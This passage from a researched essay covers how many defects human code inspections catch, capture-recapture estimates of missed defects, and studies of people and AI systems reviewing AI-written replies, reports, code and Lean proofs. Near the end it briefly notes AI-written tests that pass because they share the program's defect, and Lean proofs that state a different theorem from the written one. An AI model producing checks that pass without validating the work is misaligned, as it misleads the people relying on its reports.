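If Myers's teams had been working on a real project, and testers and customers had later found half of the defects the teams missed, the company would have recorded a catch rate of 55 percent instead of 38. Incomplete counting alone could therefore produce a gap as large as the one between Myers's result and the company average.

The number of readers also affects how many defects are found. Many experiments measure people working alone, while the companies mostly measured teams. Two independent readers who each catch 40 percent of the defects would together catch 64 percent, and three would catch 78 percent. Real teams gain less than this when their members overlook the same hard defects.

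Some experiments also gave people little time, or the participants chose not to take much. In one that Wagner lists, readers prepared for just under an hour and caught 25 to 31 percent of the defects. In the experiment with four ranges of reading time, people with a checklist caught 8.5 percent in under two hours, 17.7 percent in two to four hours and 20.9 percent in four to six. Those who took more than six hours caught slightly less than that. More time seems to help up to a point, although the slower readers may have caught more because they were more conscientious.

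The effect of unfamiliar code is harder to isolate. The Bosch developers knew their kind of software and did better than So and colleagues' teams, who were new to theirs, but those teams also had harder errors to find. Basili and Selby's professionals caught 57 percent of the defects in programs they had never seen. Those programs were short and came with specifications, so the professionals had less background to learn than they would in a large system.

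The gap between experiments and company records is smaller for professionals than Wagner's mean suggests. The Bosch pairs found about the same share of defects as the inspection teams in most company records, and the count of defects they missed was nearly complete. This makes company rates of 50 to 70 percent more believable for small teams that know the software and take their time. It doesn't support Jones's average of 85 percent for code inspections.

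The Bosch and NASA results suggest that one careful professional with a good specification catches roughly 35 to 57 percent of defects. This range is more relevant to today's code review, where a single colleague often reads a change alone. None of these experiments tested pull request review, so they can't show whether catch rates have changed since teams adopted it.

Pull requests are often small, and the reviewer usually knows the project, which should make defects easier to catch. But the reviewer may have no detailed specification to compare the code with, and must also understand how the change affects code outside it. Basili and Selby's readers caught fewer than half of the interface defects, even in programs of a few hundred lines.

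People in an experiment also know that there are defects to find. A reviewer who has approved the last twenty changes from a reliable colleague may expect no defects in the next one, and will probably read it less suspiciously than the Bosch developers read their modules.

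## The Bell Labs experiment and estimates of what was missed

Researchers can also experiment on a working project, where reviewers know the software and have a stake in the result. In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (1997), Porter, Siy and colleagues describe such an experiment at Lucent Technologies, formerly AT&T Bell Laboratories. Six developers were writing a compiler, about 55,000 new lines of C++, for engineers who worked on a telephone switch. Between June 1994 and December 1995, the researchers randomly chose how colleagues would inspect each piece of code, which was typically about 300 lines long.

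They drew the reviewers from a pool of 11 experienced developers, six from the compiler project and five from other projects. A team had one, two or four reviewers besides the author. Some code went to one team and some to two different teams. With two teams, the author either repaired the defects from one inspection before the next began or left all repairs until both were over. The company's usual practice was a single team of four, and the researchers ruled out two teams of four as too expensive. The 88 inspections were divided as follows:

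| Reviewers per team | One team | Two teams, repairs in between | Two teams, no repairs in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 18 |
| 2 | 26 | 4 | 15 |
| 4 | 13 | – | – |

The numbers are uneven partly because the researchers had agreed to drop any arrangement that put the project at risk. Early in 1995 they stopped using single-reviewer inspections, which found too few defects, and stopped repairing defects between one team's inspection and the next, which took too long.

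The inspections resembled Fagan's, except that reviewers looked for defects during preparation and had no checklists. One of the researchers, Harvey Siy, joined the project to check the records and attended 125 of the 130 meetings.

### Defects found, but no catch rate

To compare catch rates, the researchers needed the total number of defects in each piece of code. Counting defects found in later testing and use would have taken too long, because they had to spot a harmful arrangement while the project was still running. After 34 inspections, Porter, Toman and colleagues still planned, in an interim paper with the same title, to use capture-recapture as well. They gave it up because reviewers often found no defects in common. They were left with comparing the number of defects found per thousand lines. This is a reasonable way to compare arrangements because they were assigned at random,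 but it doesn't measure the share of defects that any arrangement caught.

The median was 12 defects per thousand lines, or three to four in a typical piece of code. This count includes only true defects, which made up 18 percent of the issues that teams recorded at meetings. Another 60 percent concerned style or readability, and 22 percent needed no change.

Teams of four found no more defects per thousand lines than teams of two, although they spent more hours. Two pairs did no better than one pair or one team of four. Repairs between inspections didn't increase the number of defects found either, when the researchers compared only inspections from the same period. For two pairs, these repairs also raised the typical wait for the last meeting from about 10 working days to 20. A lone reviewer found fewer defects than a pair, which was the only clear difference.

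Porter and colleagues suggest that companies could cut their teams from four reviewers to two without losing effectiveness. But in some of their data, extra reviewers seem to have helped. When two teams inspected the same code, they found almost entirely different defects. Two pairs usually found about the same number each, so the second pair nearly doubled the total. Combining independent searches also brought large gains in the earlier experiments.

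Yet code that two pairs inspected didn't yield significantly more defects than code that one pair inspected. Inspectors may have read less carefully when another pair was going to read the same code. Or the large differences between pieces of code may have hidden the gain.

The experiment may have been less sensitive than the researchers expected. They had calculated by simulation that five inspections per arrangement could reveal a difference of 7.5 percentage points in the catch rate. But the simulated code had 53 to 107 defects per thousand lines. If the real code had that many, the typical inspection caught only 11 to 23 percent of them. If it had far fewer, catch rates varied more by chance than in the simulation, and the researchers could have missed differences larger than 7.5 points.

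### The effect of reviewers and code

In a follow-up, *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (1997), Porter, Siy and colleagues looked for other reasons why some inspections found many more defects than others. They built a statistical model of the number of defects found in each of the 88 inspections. The table shows how much variation each factor explained, as a sum of squares, so only the relative sizes matter:

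| Factor | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Size of the code | 59.6 |
| Part of the compiler | 43.8 |
| Whether reviewer F took part | 34.7 |
| Whether reviewer B took part | 32.6 |
| Repairs between teams | 4.0 |
| Team size | 2.7 |
| Number of teams | 1.1 |
| Unexplained | 192.1 |

The model accounts for about half of the variation. Each of the two reviewers mattered about four times as much as team size, number of teams and repairs combined. Porter and colleagues concluded that companies would gain more from better ways of reading than from reorganising their teams.

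The table's top two factors probably reflect where the defects were more than how well people read, since longer pieces of code can contain more defects. The model also can't separate the effect of the author from that of the part of the compiler. For example, one developer wrote 17 of the 19 pieces that handled the symbol table, the compiler's record of the names in a program.

The reviewers' effect is better evidence about catch rates, because the researchers assigned reviewers at random. Both B and F belonged to the team writing the compiler. Their knowledge of it may have helped, but the other four developers on that team had no comparable effect. Reviewer F, who reported an unusually high proportion of true defects, never reviewed code alone, which may partly explain why lone reviewers did badly. In the model, which accounts for who took part, team size made no significant difference.

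The time a reviewer spent preparing correlated only weakly (0.26) with the number of defects they found. Even that correlation doesn't prove that more preparation time helps, because finding and writing up defects also takes time.

After the first three months, the median number of true defects found per thousand lines of code fell from 18 to 10, but the total number of issues raised did not fall. The programmers may have learned to write better code, or the reviewers may have become worse at finding true defects. Porter and colleagues could not tell which, because they did not know how many defects the code contained.

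### Estimating the total from two reviewers

Capture-recapture would have supplied that number if it had worked. Suppose two reviewers read the same code separately. Anna finds 20 defects and Ben finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. Ben therefore found half of Anna's 20 defects. If he was just as good at finding the defects that Anna missed, his 15 are half of all the defects, and the total is 30:

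estimated total = Anna's defects × Ben's defects ÷ defects both found = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Together they found 25 different defects (20 + 15 − 10), so 5 remain, and their combined catch rate is 83 percent. The number missed can also be calculated directly:

defects missed = found only by Anna × found only by Ben ÷ found by both = 10 × 5 ÷ 10 = 5

A small change in the overlap greatly changes the estimate of missed defects. The estimate is 2 with 12 defects in common and 10.5 with 8. With none in common, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.

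Reviewers in the Bell Labs experiment found too few defects for the overlap between their findings to give a reliable estimate of how many they had missed. Lawrence Votta, one of the researchers, had earlier helped apply this estimation method to design inspections. Briand and colleagues report that most of those inspections found 20 to 50 defects, compared with three or four in a typical piece of the compiler reviewed in the experiment.

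The lack of overlap also suggests that individual catch rates were low. If a piece of code has eight defects and two reviewers each independently have a 50 percent chance of catching each one, they will have at least one defect in common about nine times out of ten. At Bell Labs, the median overlap was zero. With eight defects, a median of zero would mean each reviewer caught less than about 29 percent, unless they were looking for different kinds of defect.

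### When the assumptions fail

The two-reviewer formula assumes that both people read the same version, so the author must not fix anything between their reviews. It also assumes that they work independently, which *Use of capture-recapture techniques to estimate population size and population totals* (1994) calls a key assumption of the method. Anna and Ben can differ in skill, but each must be as likely to find one defect as any other.

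The estimate also depends on recognising when two reports describe the same defect. Statisticians have the same problem when they match people across two official lists. In *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews*, Dasylva, Goussanou and Nambeu (2024) warn that wrong matches and missed matches can both bias the result. If Anna and Ben described two of their ten shared defects so differently that nobody noticed the match, the estimated total would rise from 30 to 37.5. False alarms also tend to inflate the estimate, since they lengthen the lists and usually appear on only one.

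The assumption that all defects are equally easy to find is the least realistic. Suppose a program has 40 defects. Half are easy, and each reviewer has an 80 percent chance of finding any one of them. The other half are hard, with a 20 percent chance. On average, the results are:

| | Easy defects | Hard defects | All defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Found by each reviewer | 16 | 4 | 20 |
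| Found by both | 12.8 | 0.8 | 13.6 |
| Found by neither | 0.8 | 12.8 | 13.6 |

The formula gives a total of 20 × 20 ÷ 13.6, or about 29 defects instead of the actual 40. By this estimate, the reviewers missed 3 defects and caught 90 percent, when they actually missed between 13 and 14 and caught 66 percent.

The estimate is too low because nearly all the overlap comes from the easy defects. Half of each reviewer's chances are 80 percent and half are 20 percent, so the average chance is 50 percent. But a reviewer finds 68 percent of the defects that the other one found, because most of those are easy. In general, if *p* is the chance that a reviewer finds a particular defect, and both reviewers have the same chance for each defect,

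estimated total ≈ true total × (average of *p*)² ÷ average of *p*²

The two averages on the right are equal only if every defect has the same *p*. Otherwise the estimate is too low.

Defects that neither reviewer can find don't affect the estimate. If Anna and Ben's program also contained ten mistakes in the requirements, and both of them trusted the requirements, the estimate would still be 30, although the true number would be 40. The fault behind the Endeavour's rendezvous problem was of this kind.

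Conferring also makes the estimate too low. If Anna tells Ben about three defects he hadn't found and he adds them to his list, his list has 18 defects, 13 of which are also on hers. The estimated number of missed defects falls from 5 to 2.7, although they have found nothing new. If they share everything, their lists are identical and the formula gives zero missed defects. Reviewers therefore have to hand in their lists before the meeting.

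Dividing up the work has the opposite effect. If Anna concentrates on interfaces and Ben on calculations, they will find few of the same defects even if together they find nearly all of them, so the estimate will be too high.

### Tests against known totals

Briand and colleagues measured these estimation errors on requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects each. In experiments at NASA, six to eight software professionals had individually reviewed each document. Briand and colleagues combined these reviewers into every possible team of two to six, estimated the total number of defects from each team's lists, and compared the estimate with the true number. They tried six estimators (formulas for the total), some of which allow for differences between reviewers, between defects, or both.

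The median estimates from the three steadiest estimators were 36 to 52 percent too low with two reviewers and 28 to 34 percent too low with three. With four or more reviewers, the estimators that allow for some defects being harder to find than others had median errors of 5 to 16 percent. Some of the other estimators came closer for small teams but were occasionally far off. One estimate from three reviewers was 15 times the true number.

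For four or five reviewers, Briand and colleagues recommend an estimator called the jackknife, which uses the number of defects that only one reviewer found. In its simplest version, with *k* reviewers,

estimated total = defects found + (*k* − 1) ÷ *k* × defects found by only one reviewer

If four reviewers find 25 defects, 8 of which were each found by just one reviewer, the estimated total is 25 + ¾ × 8, or 31. The idea is that when many defects were each found by just one reviewer, the group probably missed many more.

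An error in the estimated total produces a larger percentage error in the estimated number of defects missed. If four reviewers find 60 of 100 defects and the estimated total is 84, or 16 percent too low, they will appear to have missed 24 defects instead of 40. If two reviewers find 45 of the 100 and the estimate is 36 percent too low, they will appear to have missed 19 instead of 55, and their catch rate will appear to be 70 percent instead of 45.

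The tests also provide indirect evidence on catch rates. A jackknife estimate can't be lower than the number of defects found, and with two reviewers the median estimate was 52 percent below the true total, so the typical pair of NASA professionals must have found fewer than half the defects. The Bosch pairs did better, but they were reading a familiar kind of software.

Estimates from small teams are usually too low, so Briand and colleagues tried multiplying them by a fixed correction factor. They calculated the factor from all the documents but one and applied it to the remaining one. This improved the average but not the individual results. Estimates that had been far too low often stayed too low, and those that had been about right became too high. The correction also increased the scatter, since doubling every estimate, for example, doubles the differences between them.

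More elaborate corrections have produced better estimates. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, separated defects that many reviewers had found from those that few had found, and adjusted the estimates using past experience. This improved the estimates, but the reviewers were looking for spelling and grammar mistakes in a text. Runeson and Wohlin (1998), in *An Experimental Evaluation of an Experience-Based Capture-Recapture Method in Software Code Inspections*, also got significantly better estimates for programs written in C. The ordinary estimates in that experiment were too high, which they thought was because the reviewers had already found nearly all the defects.

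Walia and Carver (2008), in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, used requirements documents from a student project that went on to build the software. The estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after a second inspection of the same documents, so a manager can't assume that an estimate is a lower limit.

### How many reviewers are enough

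Briand and colleagues advise against using capture-recapture with fewer than four reviewers unless a company has shown that it works there, though they mention another study in which some estimators worked reasonably well with three. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) cites texts on animal populations that recommend a higher minimum of five rounds of trapping, and preferably seven or ten.

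The number of defects also affects how well capture-recapture works. When Briand and colleagues tested estimators on the requirements for a cash machine and a parking garage, some improved considerably as the number of defects rose from 6 to 12, but little after that. At Bell Labs, four people read the same version of the code in only 28 of the 88 inspections, and a typical piece of code yielded only three or four defects. Capture-recapture would probably have been unreliable there even if every pair of reviewers had found a defect in common.

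Researchers don't fully agree on the best estimator. *Investigation of the Effect of the Number of Inspectors* favours a different group, sample coverage estimators, because they needed the fewest reviewers to become accurate. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues reviewed the field in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* and found that most evaluations recommended the jackknife, but that there was little experience of using the method in practice. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002) point out in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections* that most studies give a single number without a margin of error, so a manager who reads that 5 defects remain may not realise that the data are also compatible with 15.

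For reviews by one or two people, a simpler option is to ask the reviewers what share of the defects they think they found. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which such guesses had a median error of zero. This only means that high and low guesses balanced out, so any one guess could still be far off.

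## How many errors people catch in AI output

In a 2025 known-defect experiment, 20 primary care physicians corrected only about a third of the faulty AI-drafted replies to patients. In a 2026 experiment of the same kind, doctoral students checking claims from long AI-written research reports caught between 53 and 73 percent of the planted errors.

### Physicians and AI-drafted replies

Many doctors use AI tools to draft replies to messages from patients on online portals, and they should read and correct each draft before sending it. Biro and colleagues used a simulation to test how well this works. They published the results in *npj Digital Medicine*, and PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises them. The physicians came from 13 clinical sites of a hospital system in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each received 18 patient messages with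 AI drafts, and four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions.

On average, a physician left 66.6 percent of the faulty drafts uncorrected. This figure measures removal efficiency because Biro and colleagues examined the edited replies, so a physician who noticed an error but left it in counted as missing it. For each of the four faulty drafts, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the error. Given the average, about six or seven must have corrected each one, so the low correction rate wasn't due to one unusually hard error. Only one physician corrected all four.

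Four errors are too few to give a precise rate. Physicians may also take more care with real patients than in a simulation, or less on a busy day. Medical Economics described the errors as having serious implications for safety. It is unclear from the PcMED Project summary whether the physicians knew that some drafts were faulty, or how often they needlessly changed correct ones.

### Doctoral students and long research reports

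*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested PhD students on much longer material, the sourced reports that "deep research" systems write after searching the web. Each student wrote research questions in a field where they had published as first author, then chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The main test covered 15 reports, so apparently only five students took part.

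The researchers drew about 40 claims from each report, favouring important and risky ones. They hid 143 test claims among the 621 claims. They made 120 of these by altering a real sentence to introduce an error, such as a reversed cause and effect, a misattributed source or a finding stretched beyond its field. The other 23 were true. The students knew they had to pass hidden tests to receive full pay.

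They judged 87 of the 143 test claims correctly, or 60.8 percent. This isn't a catch rate, because it also counts true claims that the students accepted. Someone who rejected every claim without reading it would have scored 84 percent. But the catch rate must lie within certain limits, since

errors caught = 87 − true claims accepted

If the students accepted all 23 true claims, they caught 64 of the 120 errors, or 53 percent. If they wrongly rejected all 23, they caught 87 errors, or 73 percent. People who know their subject probably accept most true claims, so the real figure is likely in the lower part of this range. If the students accepted 18 true claims, for example, they caught 58 percent of the errors, about the same as the professionals who read unfamiliar code in Basili and Selby's experiment.

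The students had several advantages over the physicians. They had a financial reason to be careful, and they judged one marked claim at a time. They also had more reason to be suspicious, because about two fifths of the claims they saw were wrong, compared with 4 of the physicians' 18 drafts. Even without the planted errors, 27 percent of the claims were unsupported.

Someone checking a whole report would probably do worse than the students. In a pilot, accuracy fell as the reports got longer, so Huang and colleagues switched to a sample of claims. Even with sampling, experts spent over 400 hours on the complete set of 944 claims, which included claims from five more reports on computer science. That is about 25 minutes per claim. At that pace, a report with 300 claims would take 125 hours.

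### AI-written code

Recent studies of AI-written code don't measure what share of its defects human reviewers catch. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compares how people review AI-generated and human-written pull requests in the same projects. It categorizes the reviewers' activity, but reviewers can be active and still miss defects.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a long-term study of one company, tested whether reviewers let more defects through in AI-written code by tracking bug fixes after review. Developers opened a bug fix within seven days after an AI-written pull request 5.3 percentage points more often than after other pull requests, for which the rate was 45.5 percent. However, they also opened a pull request for a new feature 4.8 points more often, so they were probably just busier. The remaining difference was well under one point and could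 easily be chance.

This result is mildly reassuring about the code that reached users, but the catch rate could still be low. AI-written code might contain fewer defects to begin with, and the study didn't count fixes by other people or link fixes to the lines that caused the problems.

Reviewers miss some defects. *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes 163 lines of AI-written code that had passed the automated checks and that a developer had approved. A further review by an AI system raised two serious problems, one of them a list of permitted tools that left out five common ones. A rate can't be calculated from a single case, so for now the best guide to the share of defects a lone reviewer catches in AI-written code is the 35 to 57 percent from experiments on human-written code.

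### AI reviewers working alone

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested much stronger models than OpenAI's 2024 experiment with AI code critics. It ran AI reviewers on pull requests with known bugs. Human reviewers had found some of these bugs before the change was merged, and people had found the others only later. The top five findings of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 covered 79.6 percent of the early bugs and 64.2 percent of the late ones, for an average of 71.9 percent.

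The 64.2 percent figure is more useful because it covers bugs that human reviewers had missed. It probably overstates the catch rate for all such bugs, since those nobody has found yet may also be harder for an AI reviewer to find. Counting the top five findings also allows for several false alarms per pull request. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research and practice, concludes that AI is better at finding bugs than at determining which of its findings are real.

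False alarms make a large difference to how useful a checker is. Huang and colleagues ran several AI fact-checkers on their 621 claims. The catch rates in this table are approximate, because they have to be calculated from the published accuracy figures:

| AI checker | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFact-Eval, using GPT-5 | About 80% | 8% |
| SAFE, using GPT-4.1 | About 80% | 59% |
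| GPT-Researcher, using GPT-4.1 | Under 30% | 1% |

SAFE breaks a sentence into small facts and looks for search results that support each one. It catches about as many errors as DeepFact-Eval, which reads whole documents, but it also flags more than half of the true claims, which a person would then have to recheck. GPT-Researcher accepts nearly every claim. DeepFact-Eval's results may be somewhat inflated, because experts revised the answer key after seeing its verdicts.

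AI reviewers also need something to compare the work with. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested them on several short functions, each with one planted bug. Some bugs broke a convention of a particular trade, such as spreading an insurance premium over a fixed 365 days instead of the actual number of days. Detection ranged from 0 to 100 percent, depending on the model and on how much outside knowledge the bug required. IBM's Shuttle inspectors were similarly limited when the requirements themselves were wrong.

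Several AI reviewers together catch more defects than one does, as with human reviewers. In *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development*, one AI review found 57 percent of the defects in five documents, and a panel of three AI reviewers with different roles found 84 percent. Three reviews at 57 percent each would have found 92 percent if their misses were independent, so the reviewers probably tended to miss the same defects. The documents came from the project that developed the method, so the rates may not apply elsewhere.

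### People with an AI assistant

After the students had given their own verdicts, Huang and colleagues showed them the verdicts and reasons of an AI checker. The students could then change their minds. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of test claims in the first round:

| Student's first verdict | AI verdict | Claims | Correct after the second look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
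| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The AI checker alone was right on 104 of the 143 claims, or 73 percent. The students' final verdicts were right on 115, or 80 percent, which was better than either the students or the checker did alone. The students accepted most of the checker's valid corrections, and it misled them on only 4 of the 23 claims where they had been right and it was wrong.

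The person and the assistant both misjudged 16 claims, and none of the final verdicts on those claims was right. People are asked to recheck a claim when their verdict differs from the assistant's, so a shared error can easily go unnoticed. An assistant therefore helps most when it makes different mistakes from the person using it.

Two more rounds with stronger checkers raised accuracy to 85.3 percent and then to 90.9 percent (130 of 143 claims). By the same reasoning as before, the students and their assistants had by then caught between 89 and 100 percent of the planted errors. No control group rechecked the claims without AI, so some of the gain may have come from the extra time. But all three rounds together took about half as long as the students' original check.

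An assistant can also make people worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. Each came with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. These are the shares of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

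| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column in effect shows how often radiologists caught wrong suggestions. Even the most experienced radiologists overrode fewer than half. Radiologists also disagreed with about a fifth of the correct suggestions, so they were not simply copying the answer.

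The radiologists and the students worked under very different conditions. The students gave their own verdict before they saw the AI's, they could read its reasons, and the researchers had told them that both sides made mistakes. The radiologists saw the AI's suggestion from the start and had just seen ten correct ones in a row. An assistant is probably safer if the reviewer reads the material before seeing its output, though neither experiment tested the order directly.

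*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* gives 82.1 percent as the share of bugs that human and AI reviewers would catch together. No human reviewers actually worked with the AI to produce this figure. It is the average of 100 percent, for the bugs that people had already caught, and 64.2 percent, for those they had missed. Weighting the two groups equally amounts to assuming that people catch half of all bugs. For a human catch rate *h*, the combined rate is

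*h* + (1 − *h*) × 0.642

which gives 75 percent if people catch 30 percent of the bugs and 86 percent if they catch 60. The calculation also assumes that people recognise every valid AI finding, whereas the students rejected 8 of the 40 corrections that would have helped them.

### The lack of a full formal inspection

None of these studies put AI output through a full formal inspection with a known number of defects, and such an experiment may not exist yet. The physicians and students all worked alone.

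*Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (Calboreanu, 2026) is the closest case study, but its inspectors were AI models. They used a checklist to audit 7,152 lines of written instructions for a group of AI agents. Over nine rounds, with someone repairing the defects between rounds, they found 15, 8, 12, 2, 8, 1, 4, 1 and 0 defects, 51 in all. Calboreanu calls the method a walkthrough because it had no separate moderator, reader and recorder. The models also belonged to the same family as the one that wrote the instructions, so they may have tended to overlook the same problems.

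The first round found 15 of the 51 defects, or 29 percent, but that isn't its catch rate, because some repairs may have introduced new defects and later rounds compared files that the first had examined separately. One clean round doesn't prove that no defects remained. The audit found only one defect in round six but four more in round seven, and Calboreanu recommends stopping only after two clean rounds in a row.

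Calboreanu did use a known total in a small additional test, with five defects planted in 114 lines of text. Twelve separate runs, using models from four companies, together found all five.

### Errors in mathematical proofs

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal AI model. It withdrew three of them the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A single sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

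The three withdrawn manuscripts are 0.4 percent of the 722, but this doesn't give a catch rate or a reliable error rate, because nobody knows how many errors the manuscripts contained or how many of them anyone had read closely by then. Readers had caught all the serious errors if the sign error was the only one, but only 5 percent if there were 20. In mid-November, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, still mentioned only these three withdrawals. The other manuscripts may be sound, or few people may have worked through them.

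About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, but the three withdrawn ones did not. Passing this check means the proof is correct for the theorem as written in the code, which may differ from the one in the manuscript. Xena gives the example of someone trying to write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The obvious two lines of Lean are wrong because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

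In about 38 of OpenAI's 290 results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the main theorem. For a manuscript on Lech's conjecture, a problem open since 1960, the code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main result.

A Lean proof doesn't show that the written proof is free of errors. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, doesn't match its written proof. An AI system that translates a flawed argument into Lean can produce a valid proof of the same theorem. The theorem is then proved, but the flaw stays in the written proof and nobody has counted it.

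Human proofs contain undetected errors too. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math published a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a result about the basic building blocks of symmetry. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages by some 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that most of the problems found were minor, such as typographical errors, mistakes in tables and missing assumptions, but 34 were more noteworthy, or about one per 440 pages. The most substantial was in a published argument for a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, avoids the problem by a different route.

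These 34 problems in the classification had survived decades of human reading, but a catch rate can't be calculated from them because nobody recorded how many problems earlier readers had found and corrected. Referees and colleagues would have caught half of the problems if they had found 34 others, and 90 percent if they had found 306 others. For OpenAI's manuscripts, the unknown number is how many errors remain undiscovered.

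### Whether AI output is harder to check

AI output may be harder to check partly because its errors read as smoothly as the rest of the text. Rasheed and Banerjee (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that most of the effort in checking an AI-written research report goes into tracing which source passage supports each sentence, rather than reading the report. The figure of 25 minutes per claim in *DeepFact* is consistent with that argument.

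People catch far more of the errors that stand out. *For the record*, a review of software that takes notes for clinicians, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. That is a reduction of 88 percent, compared with the third that the physicians achieved with AI-drafted replies. Part of the difference may be that a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence. The same review notes that omissions are especially hard to spot, because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

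Nobody seems to have isolated the effect of fluency, for instance by planting the same errors in polished and clumsy versions of a text. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this effect a plausible concern that the studies it examined had not tested directly.

The evidence on trust is stronger. Ninety percent of the physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment called the drafts trustworthy, although they had left most of the errors uncorrected. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites research in which developers skipped careful review and rated AI-written code as more secure than human-written code. It also cites a study in which 45 percent of AI-written code samples failed security tests.

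Another problem is that AI systems produce text and code faster than people can read them, and reviewing the output can cancel out the time saved. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 online conversations between patients and doctors, from which researchers concluded that physicians may spend longer editing an AI draft than they would writing the reply. A physician in that position has a strong incentive to read less carefully.

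AI output is often well organised. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians generally found AI summaries of patient records clear, concise and in chronological order, while some found that the human summaries lacked detail and context. They noted 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries and 12 in the human ones. These counts include only the errors the clinicians noticed, so they don't show whether the better order helped them find a larger share of the errors.

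A reviewer can also ask an AI system for explanations, which a busy colleague may not have time to give. The students in *DeepFact* benefited from the checkers' written reasons. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Some were impressed that the AI had opened the papers' code and found problems, which they thought a human reviewer would not have done. But such findings take work to check. One scientist used another AI tool to check a finding, and another thought a criticism was right but said they had not read all the code.

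*Vibe Coding* cites research in which AI-written tests ran and passed but detected faults less well than tests written by people. If the same model writes the program and the tests, the same error about what the program should do can end up in both, and the tests will then pass because of the defect.

Where a machine-checked proof is possible, it gives much stronger assurance and leaves people far less to read. Axiom's proof has 43.1 million lines, which would take one person about 170 working years to read at Fagan's planned speed for operating-system code. According to Xena, the theorem's statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions, which one person could read in about 45 hours at the same speed.

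## How many flaws a review leaves in a long AI output

If an AI-written program or report contains 40 flaws and its reviewers catch 57 percent of them, about 17 remain. A flaw here means a defect in a program or a false or unsupported claim in a report. The formula is

flaws left = flaws present × (1 − catch rate)

Published measurements suggest three rates to try: 30 percent, the median in Wagner's survey; 57 percent, the most likely rate in Briand and colleagues' company benchmark; and 85 percent, Jones's average for code inspections.

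| Catch rate | Flaws left of 40, on average | Range in about 19 of 20 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28 | 22–34 |
| 57% | 17 | 11–23 |
| 85% | 6 | 2–10 |

The ranges assume that every flaw is equally easy to catch and that missing one doesn't make reviewers more likely to miss another. Reviewers who catch 85 percent of flaws would then have only a 0.15 percent chance (0.85⁴⁰) of catching all 40. They would need to catch 98.3 percent to have an even chance of catching them all. If reviewers miss flaws in bunches, for instance because they hurried through one chapter, they are more likely to catch all 40, but they still leave 6 on average.

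*Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 212 defects that had survived review and release in open-source projects. An AI judge rated 5 of them critical, 124 major and 83 minor. With the same mix, 17 remaining defects would include about 10 major ones and have a one in three chance of including at least one critical one. Half of the 212 defects took 88 days or more to fix, so a count that stopped after 90 days, like Jones's, would have missed nearly half.

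### Reasoning from the number found

Reviewers usually know how many flaws they found, but not how many there were. If they found 20, then by Fagan's reasoning about 47 remain if they caught 30 percent of the flaws, 15 if they caught 57 percent, and 4 if they caught 85 percent. Because these estimates differ so much, the number found is of little use without a fair idea of the catch rate.

By this reasoning, a longer list of finds means that more flaws remain. That makes sense if the reviewers know nothing else about the work, but they learn less from the list if they already know how many flaws such work usually has. Suppose flaws occur at random, with an average of 40 per document (a Poisson distribution), and reviewers have a 57 percent chance of catching each one. The number left then averages 17 whether they found 15 flaws or 30. A long list can also come from an unusually careful review,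 and then fewer flaws than usual remain.

Such an estimate can be far off. The first round of Calboreanu's audit found 15 defects. If that were 57 percent of the total, about 11 would have remained, but later rounds found 36 more, some of which may have come from repairs.

### Flaws added by repairs

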